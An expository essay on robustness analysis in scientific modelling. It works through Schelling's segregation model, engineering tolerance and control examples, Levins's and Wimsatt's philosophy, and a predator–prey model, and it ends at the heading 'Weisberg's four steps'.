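# Robustness analysis: testing whether a model's results are artefacts of its idealizations

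## What the test asks of a model

Robustness analysis tests whether a model's result depends on its simplifications. Researchers change a feature of the model, run it or solve it again, and check whether the result remains. The practice is common across the sciences. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, mention ecologists who vary the equations for interacting populations, physicists who perturb the equations for turbulence, and social scientists who change the rules by which simulated people move house. Philosophers trace their discussion of it mainly to the biologist Richard Levins and the philosopher William Wimsatt, and the idea has since reached machine learning.

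### Schelling's checkerboard

Anyone can run the house-moving example with coins and a sheet of paper. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how much segregation could come from individual choices about where to live, without anyone organizing it. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he scattered 138 counters of two colours at random over a board of 13 by 16 squares, leaving about a third of the squares empty. Each counter stands for a person, and the eight squares around it are that person's neighbourhood. A person is content if at least half of their neighbours have the same colour as they do. Anyone discontented moves to the nearest empty square where that condition holds. Every move changes the neighbourhoods at both ends, so some people who were content become discontented and move too. The process usually runs until everyone is content.

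Everyone would have accepted an evenly mixed neighbourhood, but most did not end up in one. At the start, people of one colour had on average 53 per cent neighbours of their own colour, and people of the other had 46 per cent. By the end of one run, these averages had risen to about five-sixths and four-fifths. The share of people with no neighbour of the other colour had risen from about 10 per cent to about 40 per cent.

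The segregation in Schelling's model could come from the grid, the movement rule or the preferences. The source matters because Schelling's ultimate concern was segregation by colour in the United States. A model is a simplified stand-in that people study to learn about something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* calls this the target system, the selected part of the world that the model represents. Unlike American cities, Schelling's model consists of identical squares, and its families all share one cut-off for moving out. Such deliberate distortions and simplifications are called idealizations. They include omissions. Schelling left out organized discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and he granted that individual choice might deserve only third place among the three subjects.

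An artefact is a result that comes from a model's idealizations or implementation, and not from what the model shares with its target system. If the segregated districts appear only because the board has square cells, they are an artefact and are not evidence about Chicago. Mistakes in a computer program can also produce misleading results. In *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) classify how errors and artefacts enter agent-based models, simulations like Schelling's in which many individuals follow simple rules.

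Opinions differ on how much Schelling's model shares with its target. The notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012) praises the model's beauty but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of American racial segregation. Clark and Fossett (2008), in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, hold that fairly simple simulations can replicate segregation patterns in real cities. Both could be right, since a model can reproduce a pattern without showing how it came about.

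### The four parts of a robustness claim

Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue in *Beyond generalization* that the claim that a result is robust is incomplete unless it specifies a condition, a range and a tolerance. They wrote their definition for machine learning, but it also fits Schelling's checkerboard model well. The result under test (their "robustness target") is the claim whose stability someone wants to check. The varied condition ("robustness modifier") is the aspect of the model that they change, and the range ("domain") is the set of changes over which they claim stability. The tolerance ("target tolerance") is how far the result may shift and still count as the same result.

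They also give the definition in symbols. Write T for the result, M for the condition, D for the range and α for the tolerance. Then T is robust to M if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α, for every m in D.

Here d measures the distance between two versions of the result, and do(M = m) means that an intervention sets the condition to m. A result that fails this test is fragile. Research on Schelling's model shows that each of the four parts can change whether a result counts as robust or fragile.

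A robustness test can change a numerical setting, an assumption or the whole modelling framework, and segregation in Schelling's model may survive one change but not another. Schelling also ran the model without a board. He placed 70 people in a row, each wanting at least half of their eight nearest neighbours to be like them, and ended with 81.5 per cent like neighbours. So the result does not need a grid, but Pancs and Vriend (2003) argue that the line and the board are qualitatively different models, so they may segregate for different reasons.

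The movement rule matters more in Schelling's segregation model. Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, ran 54 versions of the rule on a grid about 100 squares wide, with neighbourhoods that included everything within ten squares. In one version, discontented agents move to the nearest vacancy whatever its surroundings, and the population stays mixed however strongly they demand neighbours like themselves. Segregation returns when agents instead move to any vacancy that improves their situation.

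A preference for one's own group is enough to produce segregation in many versions of the model, but some versions produce it without that preference. Pancs and Vriend obtained segregation from agents who all strictly prefer perfect integration. Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2010), in *Segregation That No One Seeks*, obtained it from agents who prefer to be in the minority, provided they care about the wider community around them.

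Not every condition is worth varying. Freiesleben and Grote point out that robustness to a condition is trivial if that condition has no causal influence on the result. In Schelling's segregation model, for example, where coins on a board represent residents, replacing the pennies with nickels would teach us nothing.

The wording of the result needs the same care. In the experiments of Boke and colleagues, 34 of the 54 movement rules make a population tip from mixed to segregated as the demand for like neighbours rises. Another 10 do not, and for the other 10 it depends on how far agents search. Only 14 rules support the stronger claim that the population tips and then stays segregated at every higher demand. In the other 20 of the 34, a second shift takes the population back out of segregation, typically at a demand between 50 and 80 per cent. This happens because agents either stay put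 when no vacant site satisfies them or keep moving at random and never settle. Boke and colleagues regard this as a defect of Schelling's all-or-nothing rule for satisfaction, and it disappears when agents can accept a partial improvement.

Even "mild preferences" is ambiguous. Houkes and colleagues report that homogeneous neighbourhoods form when agents want as little as a third of their neighbours to be like them. But on his boards in 1971, Schelling found only slight segregation when agents demanded about one-third, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one. He found striking segregation at one-half, with more than four. Boke and colleagues reran Schelling's rule by computer with neighbourhoods of the same size and put the tipping point at about 0.3, which is closer to Houkes and colleagues' claim. They may all disagree partly because they differ on how much clustering counts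 as segregation.

A dispute among sociologists depended on the range of values tested. Bruch and Mare had claimed that segregation largely disappears if people respond smoothly to every small change in a neighbourhood's make-up, rather than only when it crosses a threshold. Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008) repeated the work in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*. In both teams' models, an agent picks a home with a probability proportional to e^(βF), where F is the appeal of the neighbourhood's ethnic composition and β is the weight of that appeal relative to chance. At β = 0 agents choose at random, and at β = 55 they almost never pick a less-preferred home.

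Bruch and Mare's claim held at β = 1, where an agent with a threshold who faces equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable vacancies will pick an unacceptable one 27 per cent of the time. Above β = 3, threshold and smooth preferences both produced high segregation, and at β = 55 smooth preferences produced more. Van de Rijt and colleagues also studied a version with two neighbourhoods and smooth preferences, which was simple enough for them to calculate where the behaviour switches. The only stable outcome is an even mix up to β = 2, but at β = 3 it is a neighbourhood in which one group makes up 93 per cent. Bruch and Mare had also reported low segregation at higher values of β, but those figures came from an error, which Mare later acknowledged.

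Whether a result counts as robust depends on the tolerance, or how much the result may change, as one of Schelling's findings shows. He played out the same starting board twice, once working from the upper left corner and once from the centre outwards. Two-thirds of the population ended up with no unlike neighbours in the first run, against about 40 per cent in the second. Schelling concluded that the order of moves greatly affects the particular outcome but has little effect on its character. The result survives if the tolerance requires only that people live, on average, in neighbourhoods at least four-fifths their own colour, but it fails if the share of people without unlike neighbours may shift by no more than ten percentage points. Freiesleben and Grote hold that the right tolerance depends on the model's use, and should be tighter for a model that supports clinical decisions than for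 one that catches emails from fraudulent publishers.

### Related ideas with similar names

Machine-learning researchers often use "robust" for a deployed system that keeps working when its surroundings change. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that did as well as certified ophthalmologists during training. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because clinics had taken them in poor light. The word also describes a classifier that resists deliberate manipulation. An attacker can add imperceptible noise to a photograph of a mole and make a vulnerable classifier confidently label the mole as malignant.

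In both of these cases, researchers test whether a fixed system still does its job when its inputs change. In robustness analysis, the researcher changes the model itself to find out where a result comes from. A result can be robust in this sense even if it describes a fragile system. For example, a classifier may be fragile to faint noise, while the claim "classifiers trained in this way are fragile to faint noise" is robust across many classifiers.

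Sensitivity analysis is more closely related to robustness analysis. As Houkes and colleagues note, some fields use the term for robustness checks on numerical settings. Elsewhere it means a broader study of how a model's output responds to its inputs, often to find which inputs affect the output most. For the checkerboard model, it might rank the share of empty squares, the size of the neighbourhood and the demand for like neighbours by their effect on segregation. Robustness analysis tests whether a particular claim still holds when the model changes. An input can have a large effect without threatening that claim, for example by raising the share of like neighbours from 80 to 95 per cent.

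De-idealization means replacing an unrealistic assumption with a more realistic one. Bruch and Mare did this when they let agents make mistakes, since real people rarely count the residents of a street before choosing it. If a result changes under the more realistic assumption, then, other things equal, the new version is the better guide, and agreement with the old one matters little. Robustness analysis can use alternatives that are all equally false. In Boke and colleagues' model, some agents search the nearest squares first and others search the whole grid at random, and neither is how families find homes. If a result holds under both rules, there is some reason to think it does not depend on either false assumption. A single change to a model can serve both purposes, as Bruch and Mare's did, but the reason for trusting the result differs in each case.

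### Neural networks in brief

Schelling wrote down every rule of his model, whereas the builders of a deep neural network leave most of its details to a training process. The network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on a simple function of the sum. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error of the outputs with a formula called the loss, and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The order of the examples is often random too. A random seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so a new seed normally leads to different final weights. The training pipeline is everything that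 determines the trained network: the data, the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), the objective that the loss expresses, the settings of the optimizer that adjusts the weights, and the seed. Schelling's boards also started from a random layout, and a different order of moves led to a different final pattern. Someone who has examined only one trained network, much like someone who has seen only one finished board, cannot yet tell which of its features would come back with another seed.

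## Robustness in engineering and how the idea reached scientific models

Copies of a product differ, much as networks trained with different seeds do. No two resistors have exactly the same resistance, and customers use devices in different ways, but the product has to work for all of them. Engineers deal with this variation through tolerance analysis, robust design and robust control. The written record only partly supports the idea that scientists borrowed robustness analysis from these practices.

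### Tolerance analysis

Engineers use tolerance analysis to calculate how far a product's performance can drift when its parts differ from their nominal values. A voltage divider is a simple circuit to try it on. Two resistors in a row connect a 10 V supply to ground, and the output is the voltage at the point between them. If R₁ is the resistor on the supply side and R₂ the one on the ground side, then

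V = 10 × R₂ / (R₁ + R₂).

Two 10 kΩ resistors give an output of 5 V. But if the manufacturer guarantees each resistor only to within 5 per cent, its resistance may be anywhere from 9.5 to 10.5 kΩ. In a worst-case analysis, the engineer sets every part to its least favourable limit. With R₂ at 10.5 kΩ and R₁ at 9.5 kΩ, the output is 5.25 V, and with the values swapped it is 4.75 V.

Few circuits will contain two resistors at opposite limits, so engineers often use a second method, root-sum-square. A 5 per cent error in one resistor alone moves the output by about 0.125 V. The engineer squares the two effects, adds them and takes the square root, which gives √(0.125² + 0.125²), or about 0.18 V. The method works because the variances of independent errors add. How many circuits fall outside ±0.18 V depends on how the resistances are spread. About 3 in 1,000 fall outside if the resistances follow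 a bell curve with the 5 per cent limit at three standard deviations, and about 9 in 100 if every value within the limits is equally likely.

Suppose the customer needs 5 V to within 0.2 V. The divider fails the worst-case calculation but passes the root-sum-square one, so the engineer has to decide whether an occasional bad unit matters, as it would in a pacemaker but probably not in a toy. If it does matter, 1 per cent resistors reduce the worst-case error to 0.05 V. Engineers call the 5 per cent on the resistor a tolerance, but in a robustness claim it is the range, because it is how far the varied condition may change. The tolerance of the claim is the 0.2 V that the customer will accept.

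Root-sum-square can mislead when errors are not independent. If both resistors come from a bad batch and are 5 per cent too high, the errors cancel and the output is exactly 5 V. In other circuits, shared errors add up. Two 10 kΩ resistors in series have a total resistance of 20 kΩ. Root-sum-square gives an error of 0.7 kΩ, but the total is off by 1 kΩ if both resistors are 5 per cent too high or both 5 per cent too low.

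### Robust design

A tolerance analysis covers only the conditions that someone thought to list. The divider's output also falls when a customer connects a device that draws current from it. A 100 kΩ device lowers the output from 5 V to 4.76 V, even if both resistors have exactly their rated values.

The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi built a design method around this kind of problem. He separated control factors, which the designer sets, from noise factors, such as weather, wear and users' habits, which the designer cannot set or cannot afford to. The designer looks for control settings at which the noise has little effect, without trying to remove the noise.

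In the divider, the size of the resistors is a control factor and the customer's device is a noise factor. Two 1 kΩ resistors also give 5 V, but the same 100 kΩ device lowers the output only to 4.98 V. The engineer has made the output less sensitive to the device without buying more accurate parts or restricting what customers connect. However, the divider draws ten times as much current, 5 mA instead of 0.5 mA, which matters if it runs on a battery.

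Often no formula connects the factors to the result, so the designer has to experiment. Designers usually run each candidate design under the same set of noise conditions and compare the average performance and the spread. The number of runs grows quickly. Four control factors with two settings each make 16 designs, and testing each under four noise conditions takes 64 runs. Taguchi used tables that cover only some of the combinations. Statisticians have criticized his experiments as inefficient and some of his statistics as mistaken.

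### Robust control

Control engineers call the system they control the plant, whether it is a motor, an aircraft or a chemical works. They never know the plant exactly, so in robust control they define a set of plants that the real one might be, called the uncertainty set. They then prove that a single controller keeps every plant in the set stable, meaning that a disturbance dies away instead of growing.

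For example, let x be the number of degrees by which a chemical reactor exceeds its target temperature. The reaction feeds on its own heat, so if nobody intervenes the excess grows by ax degrees per minute. The controller removes kx degrees per minute. Together they give

dx/dt = (a − k)x,

and the excess dies away only if k is greater than a. Suppose the engineer's best estimate of a is 2, but it could be anything from 1 to 3. A controller with k = 2.5 copes with the best estimate and fails if a turns out to be 3. A controller with k = 4 works for the whole set, because a − k is never above −1. This line of algebra covers infinitely many reactors, which no series of test runs could do.

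The proof holds only for plants in the uncertainty set. If the cooling takes 24 seconds to respond to the temperature, the controller with k = 4 fails for every value of a from 1 to 3, because the cooling arrives too late and the temperature swings more and more widely. The longest delay at which the controller still works is about 20 seconds if a is 1 and 16 seconds if a is 3. An engineer who had included delays in the set would have found this by calculation.

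### What the engineer starts with

In all of these examples, a specification gives the conditions that vary and their ranges: 5 per cent for the resistors, 100 kΩ or more for the customer's device, and 1 to 3 for the reactor's self-heating. Specifications can be wrong, as the slow cooling shows, but the engineer has one to work from. The product also has a required function, which determines what counts as failure. The engineer can build the product, test it and change it if it fails.

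Nobody had specified which features of Schelling's checkerboard to vary or how far, and the lack of such a specification is still the main difficulty in choosing what to test. His model also had no required function, since he was trying to find out what the rules would produce. An engineer is right to adjust a failed divider until it passes, but redesigning a model until a fragile result came back would make no sense, because it would discard the information that the result is fragile.

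### Levins and the robust theorem

Histories of robustness analysis usually include work from other fields. In the 1950s, the statistician George Box called a test "robust" if it still gave sound answers when the data broke some of its assumptions. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued for measuring traits by several methods, to check that an apparent trait was not a by-product of one kind of test. Houkes and colleagues trace the current discussion of robustness in scientific models to a population biologist.

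In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) asked how to model species that evolve, age and compete in a changing environment. A faithful model might need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations. Some of the parameters would each take a lifetime to measure, even good computers could not solve the equations, and the solution would be too complicated to mean anything. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins held that they cannot maximize generality, realism and precision in the same manageable model. He chose to give up precision. His models often specify only whether a curve rises or falls, or which way it bends, and they yield predictions of the form "more of this in the tropics than in temperate regions".

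Even such loose models contain artificial assumptions, and a result may depend on them. Levins compared the problem to reading a map. Readers know that distances on the map correspond to distances on the ground, and that a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper. With a mathematical model, it is harder to notice when one is studying a feature of the model instead of the world. His remedy was to treat the same problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. If the models led to similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem. His conclusion, "Hence our truth is the intersection of independent lies", has become the most quoted line on the subject.

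His example of a robust theorem is that uncertain environments favour broad niches, whereas varied but predictable ones favour specialists. A niche is the range of conditions in which a species does well. One of his models has two distinct habitats. Another has a continuous range of environments and a fixed total of fitness for a population to distribute among them.

A simplified version of the continuous model, with only two kinds of weather, shows why the theorem holds. Suppose 70 per cent of years are wet and 30 per cent are dry. Growth multiplies from year to year, so a species that nearly dies out in dry years loses whatever it gained in wet ones. Its best strategy is to put 70 per cent of its fitness into wet conditions and 30 per cent into dry ones. Now suppose every year is the same, but 70 per cent of places are wet and each individual visits many of them, wet and dry. Growth then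 depends on the average over places, and the best strategy is to put everything into wet conditions.

Both of these models still leave out genetics and calculate which population would be best, without showing that evolution would move towards it. Levins therefore added a third model with one gene that has two variants, in which the rules of inheritance limit the populations that can exist. It also produced broader niches in uncertain environments, provided the environments differed enough. He had looked for an assumption that his models shared and built a model without it, which is still good practice.

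Levins also described a theorem that fails, the claim that species with a higher rate of increase have smaller average populations. It follows from a standard formula for how a population grows towards a limit, known as the logistic equation:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K).

Here x is the size of the population, r is its rate of increase and K is the number that the environment can support. Another biologist had derived the same result from a rather different model, which has many predators and prey and no K. Levins traced both results to a shared feature of the models, that a high r also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. Nobody had intended r to mean this, and it may not be true of real species.

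Levins pointed out that even in the logistic equation, subtracting a term px for animals lost to outside predators can reverse the result. When K is constant, for example, the population settles at K(1 − p/r). If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, a species with r = 0.2 settles at 500 animals and one with r = 0.5 at 800, so the faster breeder has the larger population. He concluded that the theorem was interesting but fragile, and that biologists could not assert it as a fact.

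### Wimsatt and the mathematics of reliability

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) extended the idea far beyond models. He described robustness analysis as a procedure in which researchers examine several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something and look for what stays the same across them. They then work out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on, and explain any cases where it fails. This covers both Levins's theorems and ordinary perception. We trust that a table is real partly because we find its edges in the same place by sight and by touch. Wimsatt thought that all these procedures serve to distinguish what is real and reliable from what is illusory.

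He supported this with a calculation from reliability theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate how often systems break down. If each step in an argument has an independent probability p₀ of being wrong, an argument of m steps is free of error with probability (1 − p₀)^m. With a 1 per cent chance of error per step, an argument of 50 steps has about a 39 per cent chance of containing a mistake. If several independent arguments lead to the same conclusion, and one sound argument is enough to support it, the conclusion loses its support only if all of them fail. For three such arguments, the probability of this is 0.39 cubed, or about 6 per cent. Engineers use the same principle when they fit an aircraft with several hydraulic systems.

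The gain depends on the arguments being independent. If the three arguments share their first 25 steps, a mistake in those steps ruins all of them, and the probability that all three fail rises from 6 to about 23 per cent. Wimsatt warned of this danger, which he called illusory robustness. It arises when researchers wrongly assume, on weak evidence, that their methods are independent.

The calculation is difficult to apply to Levins's models. A backup hydraulic system normally works, whereas each model contains assumptions that its maker knows to be false. The formula can still apply if "failure" means that a false assumption has led to a false result. But engineers can estimate a hydraulic system's failure rate from service records, and nobody has comparable records for the assumptions of population biology. The calculation shows why independent support is valuable, but not how much support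 a particular set of models provides. Philosophers have since disputed whether agreement among false models is evidence at all.

### How much came from engineering

Wimsatt is the most likely link between engineering and robustness analysis. He studied engineering physics and worked for a year as a designer in industry before turning to philosophy. In his paper, he compares robustness analysis with finding faults in integrated circuits, and says that scientific theories should be as easy to diagnose and repair as cars. He also cites John von Neumann's 1956 work on building reliable automata from unreliable components.

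Wimsatt does not say that the idea of robustness came from engineering. He credits Levins with introducing him to both the term and the idea, and Campbell with doing more than anyone else to make the use of multiple methods a central topic. He writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had applied reliability theory to the structure of scientific theories before. The mathematics therefore passed from engineering into the philosophy of robustness in 1981, where it gave a new justification for something that biologists and psychologists were already doing.

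Levins mentions neither engineering nor Box's statistics when he introduces robust theorems, although he may well have known the word "robust" from statisticians. Elsewhere in the same paper he coins the term "sufficient parameter" and says he modelled it on the "sufficient statistic", so he was willing to acknowledge a borrowing. That he acknowledges none for "robust" is only weak evidence that he didn't take it from statistics, since people often pick up words without remembering where. Two of the engineering practices are also unlikely sources because of their dates. Control engineers took up the word "robust" mainly in the 1970s, and Taguchi's methods became widely known outside Japan only in the 1980s. Tolerance analysis is old enough to have influenced Levins, but its resemblance to his method does not show that he drew on it. Anyone who depends on uncertain assumptions has a reason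 to try changing them, so people in several fields could have thought of it separately.

### Engineering concepts in neuroscience

In *Crash Testing an Engineering Framework in Neuroscience*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2016) argues that many of the mechanisms biologists and neuroscientists use to explain robustness, such as redundancy and fail-safes, are concepts that came from engineering. Her claim is about the robustness of living systems, not the robustness of results across models. A brain is robust in this sense if it keeps working when something disturbs it, which is closer to the robustness of the divider that holds its voltage than to that of Levins's theorem about niches.

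Chirimuuta finds that the concepts borrowed from engineering help neuroscientists in several ways. One is that they help to operationalize robustness, which means defining it so that an experiment can measure it. "The brain copes well with damage" is too vague to test. An engineer would ask which function has to survive, and what kind of damage. A neuroscientist can answer by silencing a known group of cells and recording whether an animal still performs a task it has learned.

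The concepts also suggest hypotheses about mechanisms. If the animal still performs the task, the cause might be redundancy, with a second group of cells able to do the same work. If so, the animal should fail when the experimenter silences both groups. Engineering also offers ways to quantify robustness. Bridge builders use a safety factor, the load that would break a bridge divided by the load they expect it to carry. A neuroscientist could similarly compare the number of cells a circuit has with the number it needs for the task.

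But Chirimuuta also argues that brains differ from engineered devices significantly enough to raise doubts about how far the engineering framework applies. The divider illustrates some differences. It came with a specification, whereas nobody wrote one for the brain, so researchers have to infer what a circuit is for and which disturbances it normally meets. A resistor should keep the same value for years, but connections between brain cells change with experience, and a circuit may reorganize itself after an injury. A designer can also say which part of a machine is the spare, while brain cells that look like spares in one task may be doing other work that the experiment did not measure.

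Chirimuuta concludes that using engineering concepts in neuroscience is itself a simplifying idealization. Neuroscientists describe the brain as if someone had designed it, and the description can be useful even though it is false. In a later article, *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (2022), she argues that comparing brains with things people have made, above all digital computers, underlies the idea that scientists can explain the brain at several distinct levels.

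If engineering concepts are idealizations, findings that rest on them could be artefacts of those idealizations. Suppose a research team reports that one brain circuit is a backup for another. The team could also describe the same cells without engineering terms, as a single network that readjusts its connections after damage, and compare what the two descriptions predict. A backup should take over at once, whereas a network that has to readjust should need time. If the animal recovers only after several days, the reported backup is probably an artefact of the engineering framework.

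## The whole procedure on a simple model of predators and prey

Two equations for predators and prey are enough to show a complete robustness analysis, and readers can check nearly every number with a calculator. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (Räz 2017) recounts how the equations arose. Fishing in the Adriatic declined during the First World War, and fishery statistics showed a shift towards predatory fish. The balance shifted back when fishing recovered. The zoologist Umberto D'Ancona had a hypothesis about the fish and asked the mathematician Vito Volterra to prove it. Volterra replied in 1926 with the model, which *The paradox of Vito Volterra's predator-prey model* (2018) reproduces. Alfred Lotka analysed the same equations independently. Critics have disputed the fishery statistics, but the analysis below depends only on the equations.

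### The equations and the poison

Let V be the number of prey in some area and P the number of predators. A poison kills both at the same rate δ. Fishing that removes the same proportion of each species would have the same effect. The Lotka–Volterra equations, with the poison added, are

dV/dt = rV − aVP − δV

dP/dt = abVP − mP − δP.

Without predators or poison, the prey population grows at rate r. Each predator catches aV prey per year, so it catches twice as many when there are twice as many prey. Each captured prey yields b new predators, and predators die of causes other than poison at rate m. The model's severe idealizations are that prey never run out of food or space, predators never get full, and a meal turns into young predators at once.

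At an equilibrium neither number changes. Setting both equations to zero, and dividing the first by V and the second by P, gives

V* = (m + δ)/(ab) and P* = (r − δ)/a.

With r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and m = 0.5 (all rates per year), there are 25 prey and 10 predators without poison. With δ = 0.2 there are 35 prey and 8 predators, so a poison that kills both species leaves more prey than before. Without poison, half of the predators die each year. Five captured prey make one new predator, so each predator has to catch 2.5 prey a year to keep the population steady, which it can do when there are 25 prey. The poison raises the predators' death rate to 0.7, so each predator has to catch 3.5 prey a year, which requires 35 prey.

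This effect is called the Volterra principle. It matters to farmers because spraying an insect pest that natural enemies keep in check can increase the pest's numbers.

The populations in this model do not normally sit at the equilibrium. If they start with 25 prey and 5 predators, and no poison, the predators swing between 5 and about 18 and the prey between about 9 and 54, for ever. The equilibrium still matters because it equals the average over a cycle. Dividing the prey equation by V gives

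d(ln V)/dt = r − δ − aP.

V returns to its starting value after a complete cycle, so the right-hand side must average zero over the cycle, which makes the average of P equal to (r − δ)/a. The same argument applied to the predator equation gives the average of V.

The model therefore has two results worth testing. The first result is the Volterra principle, which for now means that the poison raises the average number of prey and lowers the average number of predators. The tolerance for this result is loose, since only the directions of these changes have to stay the same. The second result is that the populations cycle endlessly.

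### Changing the numbers

Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguish three kinds of robustness by what the modeller changes. Parameter variation, the mildest change, alters only the numerical settings. Modellers often have to run a program many times to test its effects, but here the formulas are enough. Raising δ raises (m + δ)/(ab) and lowers (r − δ)/a for any positive values of r, a, b and m. The only limit is that δ must stay below r, since otherwise the prey cannot grow even without predators.

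The endless cycles also survive every change of this kind. A modeller who stopped here would conclude that both results were robust.

Varying the parameters can also separate effects that a single setting had combined. Volterra allowed the two species to die at different rates. If the poison kills only prey, at a rate of 0.2, the prey stay at 25 and the predators fall to 8. If it kills only predators, the prey rise to 35 and the predators stay at 10. In this model, poisoning one species changes only the average number of the other. It would be surprising if poisoning only the predators really left their numbers unchanged, and this result depends on an idealization.

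### Changing the assumptions

Structural variation changes what the model assumes about its target system. Houkes and colleagues note that a modeller can do this by removing or relaxing an assumption, or by adding or replacing one. An obvious candidate here is the assumption that prey could multiply without limit. Suppose the environment can support at most K of them. The prey equation becomes

dV/dt = r(1 − V/K)V − aVP − δV,

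and the predator equation stays the same. The equilibrium for the prey also stays the same, because it came from the predator equation. For the predators it is now

P* = [r(1 − V*/K) − δ]/a.

With K = 100, the poison again raises the prey from 25 to 35, and the predators fall from 7.5 to 4.5. The Volterra principle still holds, although the predators now decline by 40 per cent instead of 20 per cent. Under a stricter tolerance, such as requiring the loss to stay below 30 per cent, the result would have counted as fragile.

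The ceiling also narrows the range of δ over which more poison means more prey. The equilibrium number of predators is now 7.5 − 15δ, so they die out when δ reaches 0.5. With no predators left to remove, more poison only reduces the prey, from 50 at δ = 0.5 to 40 at δ = 0.6. Above δ = 0.75 there are fewer prey than with no poison. The claim that poisoning only the predators leaves their number unchanged is false once the ceiling is added, because such a poison lowers it from 7.5 to 6.5.

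The endless cycles disappear too. To see why, consider the quantity

Q = abV − m ln V + aP − aP* ln P,

which is smallest at the equilibrium and grows as the populations move away from it. Without a ceiling or poison, aP* equals r, and the rate of change of Q is

(abV − m)(r − aP) + (aP − r)(abV − m) = 0.

Q never changes, so the populations can neither settle down nor swing more widely. With the ceiling, the same calculation gives

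dQ/dt = −(abr/K)(V − V*)².

This is negative whenever the prey are away from their equilibrium, so the populations spiral in towards it. The endless cycles were therefore an artefact of leaving out the ceiling. With K = 100, small swings shrink to about a quarter of their size in each cycle of roughly ten years.

Any finite ceiling has this effect, but a high one damps the swings slowly. If K is 10,000, small swings take about 550 years to halve. A biologist who observed such a population for thirty years could not tell these cycles from endless ones. So the result "the populations cycle for ever" is fragile, but "the populations cycle for decades" may hold over a wide range of ceilings.

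Weisberg, in the 2006 paper that made this example a standard one in philosophy, also replaces the assumption that predators never get full. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, keeps the ceiling and changes each predator's catch from aV to

c(1 − e^(−aV/c)),

where c is the most it can catch however many prey there are. If c is 5 a year, a predator still needs 2.5 prey to replace the dead, or 3.5 with the poison, but it now takes more prey in the area for it to catch them.

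| Model | Prey, without → with poison | Predators, without → with poison | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic equations | 25 → 35 | 10 → 8 | Endless cycles that depend on the starting numbers |
| Ceiling of 100 | 25 → 35 | 7.5 → 4.5 | Swings die out |
| Ceiling of 100, predators that get full | 35 → 60 | 9.1 → 3.4 | Swings die out |

The principle holds again, but Räz found a gap in the argument for this kind of model. With other settings, the model has a limit cycle, which is a cycle that the populations approach from many different starting points. Raising the ceiling to 200 is enough to produce one when there is no poison. The populations can therefore cycle endlessly even when predators can get full, but these cycles differ from those in the basic model, whose size depends on where the populations start.

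In a limit cycle, the average need not equal the equilibrium. A nearly full predator gains little from extra prey, so predators gain less from a rise in prey than they lose from an equal fall, and the average number of prey has to be higher than the equilibrium of 35. With the same ceiling and the poison, the populations settle at an equilibrium with 60 prey. Comparing 35 with 60 therefore overstates the poison's effect, and finding out by how much would require simulating the cycle. Weisberg gives no argument that connects the equilibrium to the average in this case.

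Räz also asks why the three models agree. He proves that the poison always lowers the number of predators relative to prey at equilibrium if, as prey become more numerous, their growth rate per head does not rise and each predator catches more. All three models meet both conditions, so he regards them as special cases of one general model and not as independent evidence for the result. His proof also covers infinitely many models that nobody has examined individually. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that modellers who derive the same result in similar ways from several models in the same mathematical framework should look for a single general model that yields it.

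### Changing the modelling framework

All the equations so far treat a population as a continuous quantity that can take values like 7.5. Representational variation replaces this way of describing the target system. Weisberg and Reisman replaced it with two agent-based models, which represent animals individually.

The basic equations translate quite directly into such a model. Each time step is a hundredth of a year. In each step, every prey animal has a 1 per cent chance of producing another. Every predator has a 0.1 per cent chance of catching any given prey animal, and one catch in five produces a new predator. Every predator has a 0.5 per cent chance of dying, and the poison adds a 0.2 per cent chance of death for every animal of either species. The average rates match the equations, but what happens to each animal is now random.

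One of Weisberg and Reisman's simulations adds a poison to the wolf–sheep model that comes with NetLogo, a free program for building agent-based models. In the wolf–sheep model, the animals wander over a grid. A wolf that meets a sheep eats it and gains energy, and a wolf that runs out of energy dies. Weisberg and Reisman report that the Volterra principle holds in their agent-based models too, and conclude that it is robust in all three ways.

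The endless cycles disappear under this change too, even without a ceiling. In a population of 25 prey and 10 predators, a run of bad luck can wipe out a species permanently. Donalson and Nisbet (1999), in *Population dynamics and spatial scale*, compared the equations, in which both species persist forever, with a version in which births and deaths happen by chance. Over a wide range of sizes, the populations in the chance version died out after a time proportional to the size of the system. When modellers include space as well as chance, the populations can swing erratically for a long time, according to Dobramysl and Täuber (2013), in *Environmental vs demographic variability in stochastic predator-prey models*.

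If both species eventually die out, an average over all future time is useless. The modeller therefore has to reword the result under test, and the sensible choice is to compare averages taken while both species are still alive. Changing a model's framework often requires this kind of rewording, and the modeller then has to judge whether the reworded result is still the same result.

Agent-based models also provide weaker evidence than equations in some ways. A simulation covers only the settings that someone ran, and Räz's proof does not extend to it. Mandl, Chaturvedi and van Gerven (2026), in *Tuning Agent-Based Predator-Prey Models Toward Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, point out that small changes in the many rules and parameters of agent-based models can lead to runaway behaviour or collapse. A modeller may have to adjust such a model before it produces steady populations. If the adjustment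 aims at matching the Lotka–Volterra equations, later agreement with those equations is weaker evidence than it appears. Anyone who reports such a test should say how they chose the settings, and whether they did so before adding the poison.

### Weisberg's four steps

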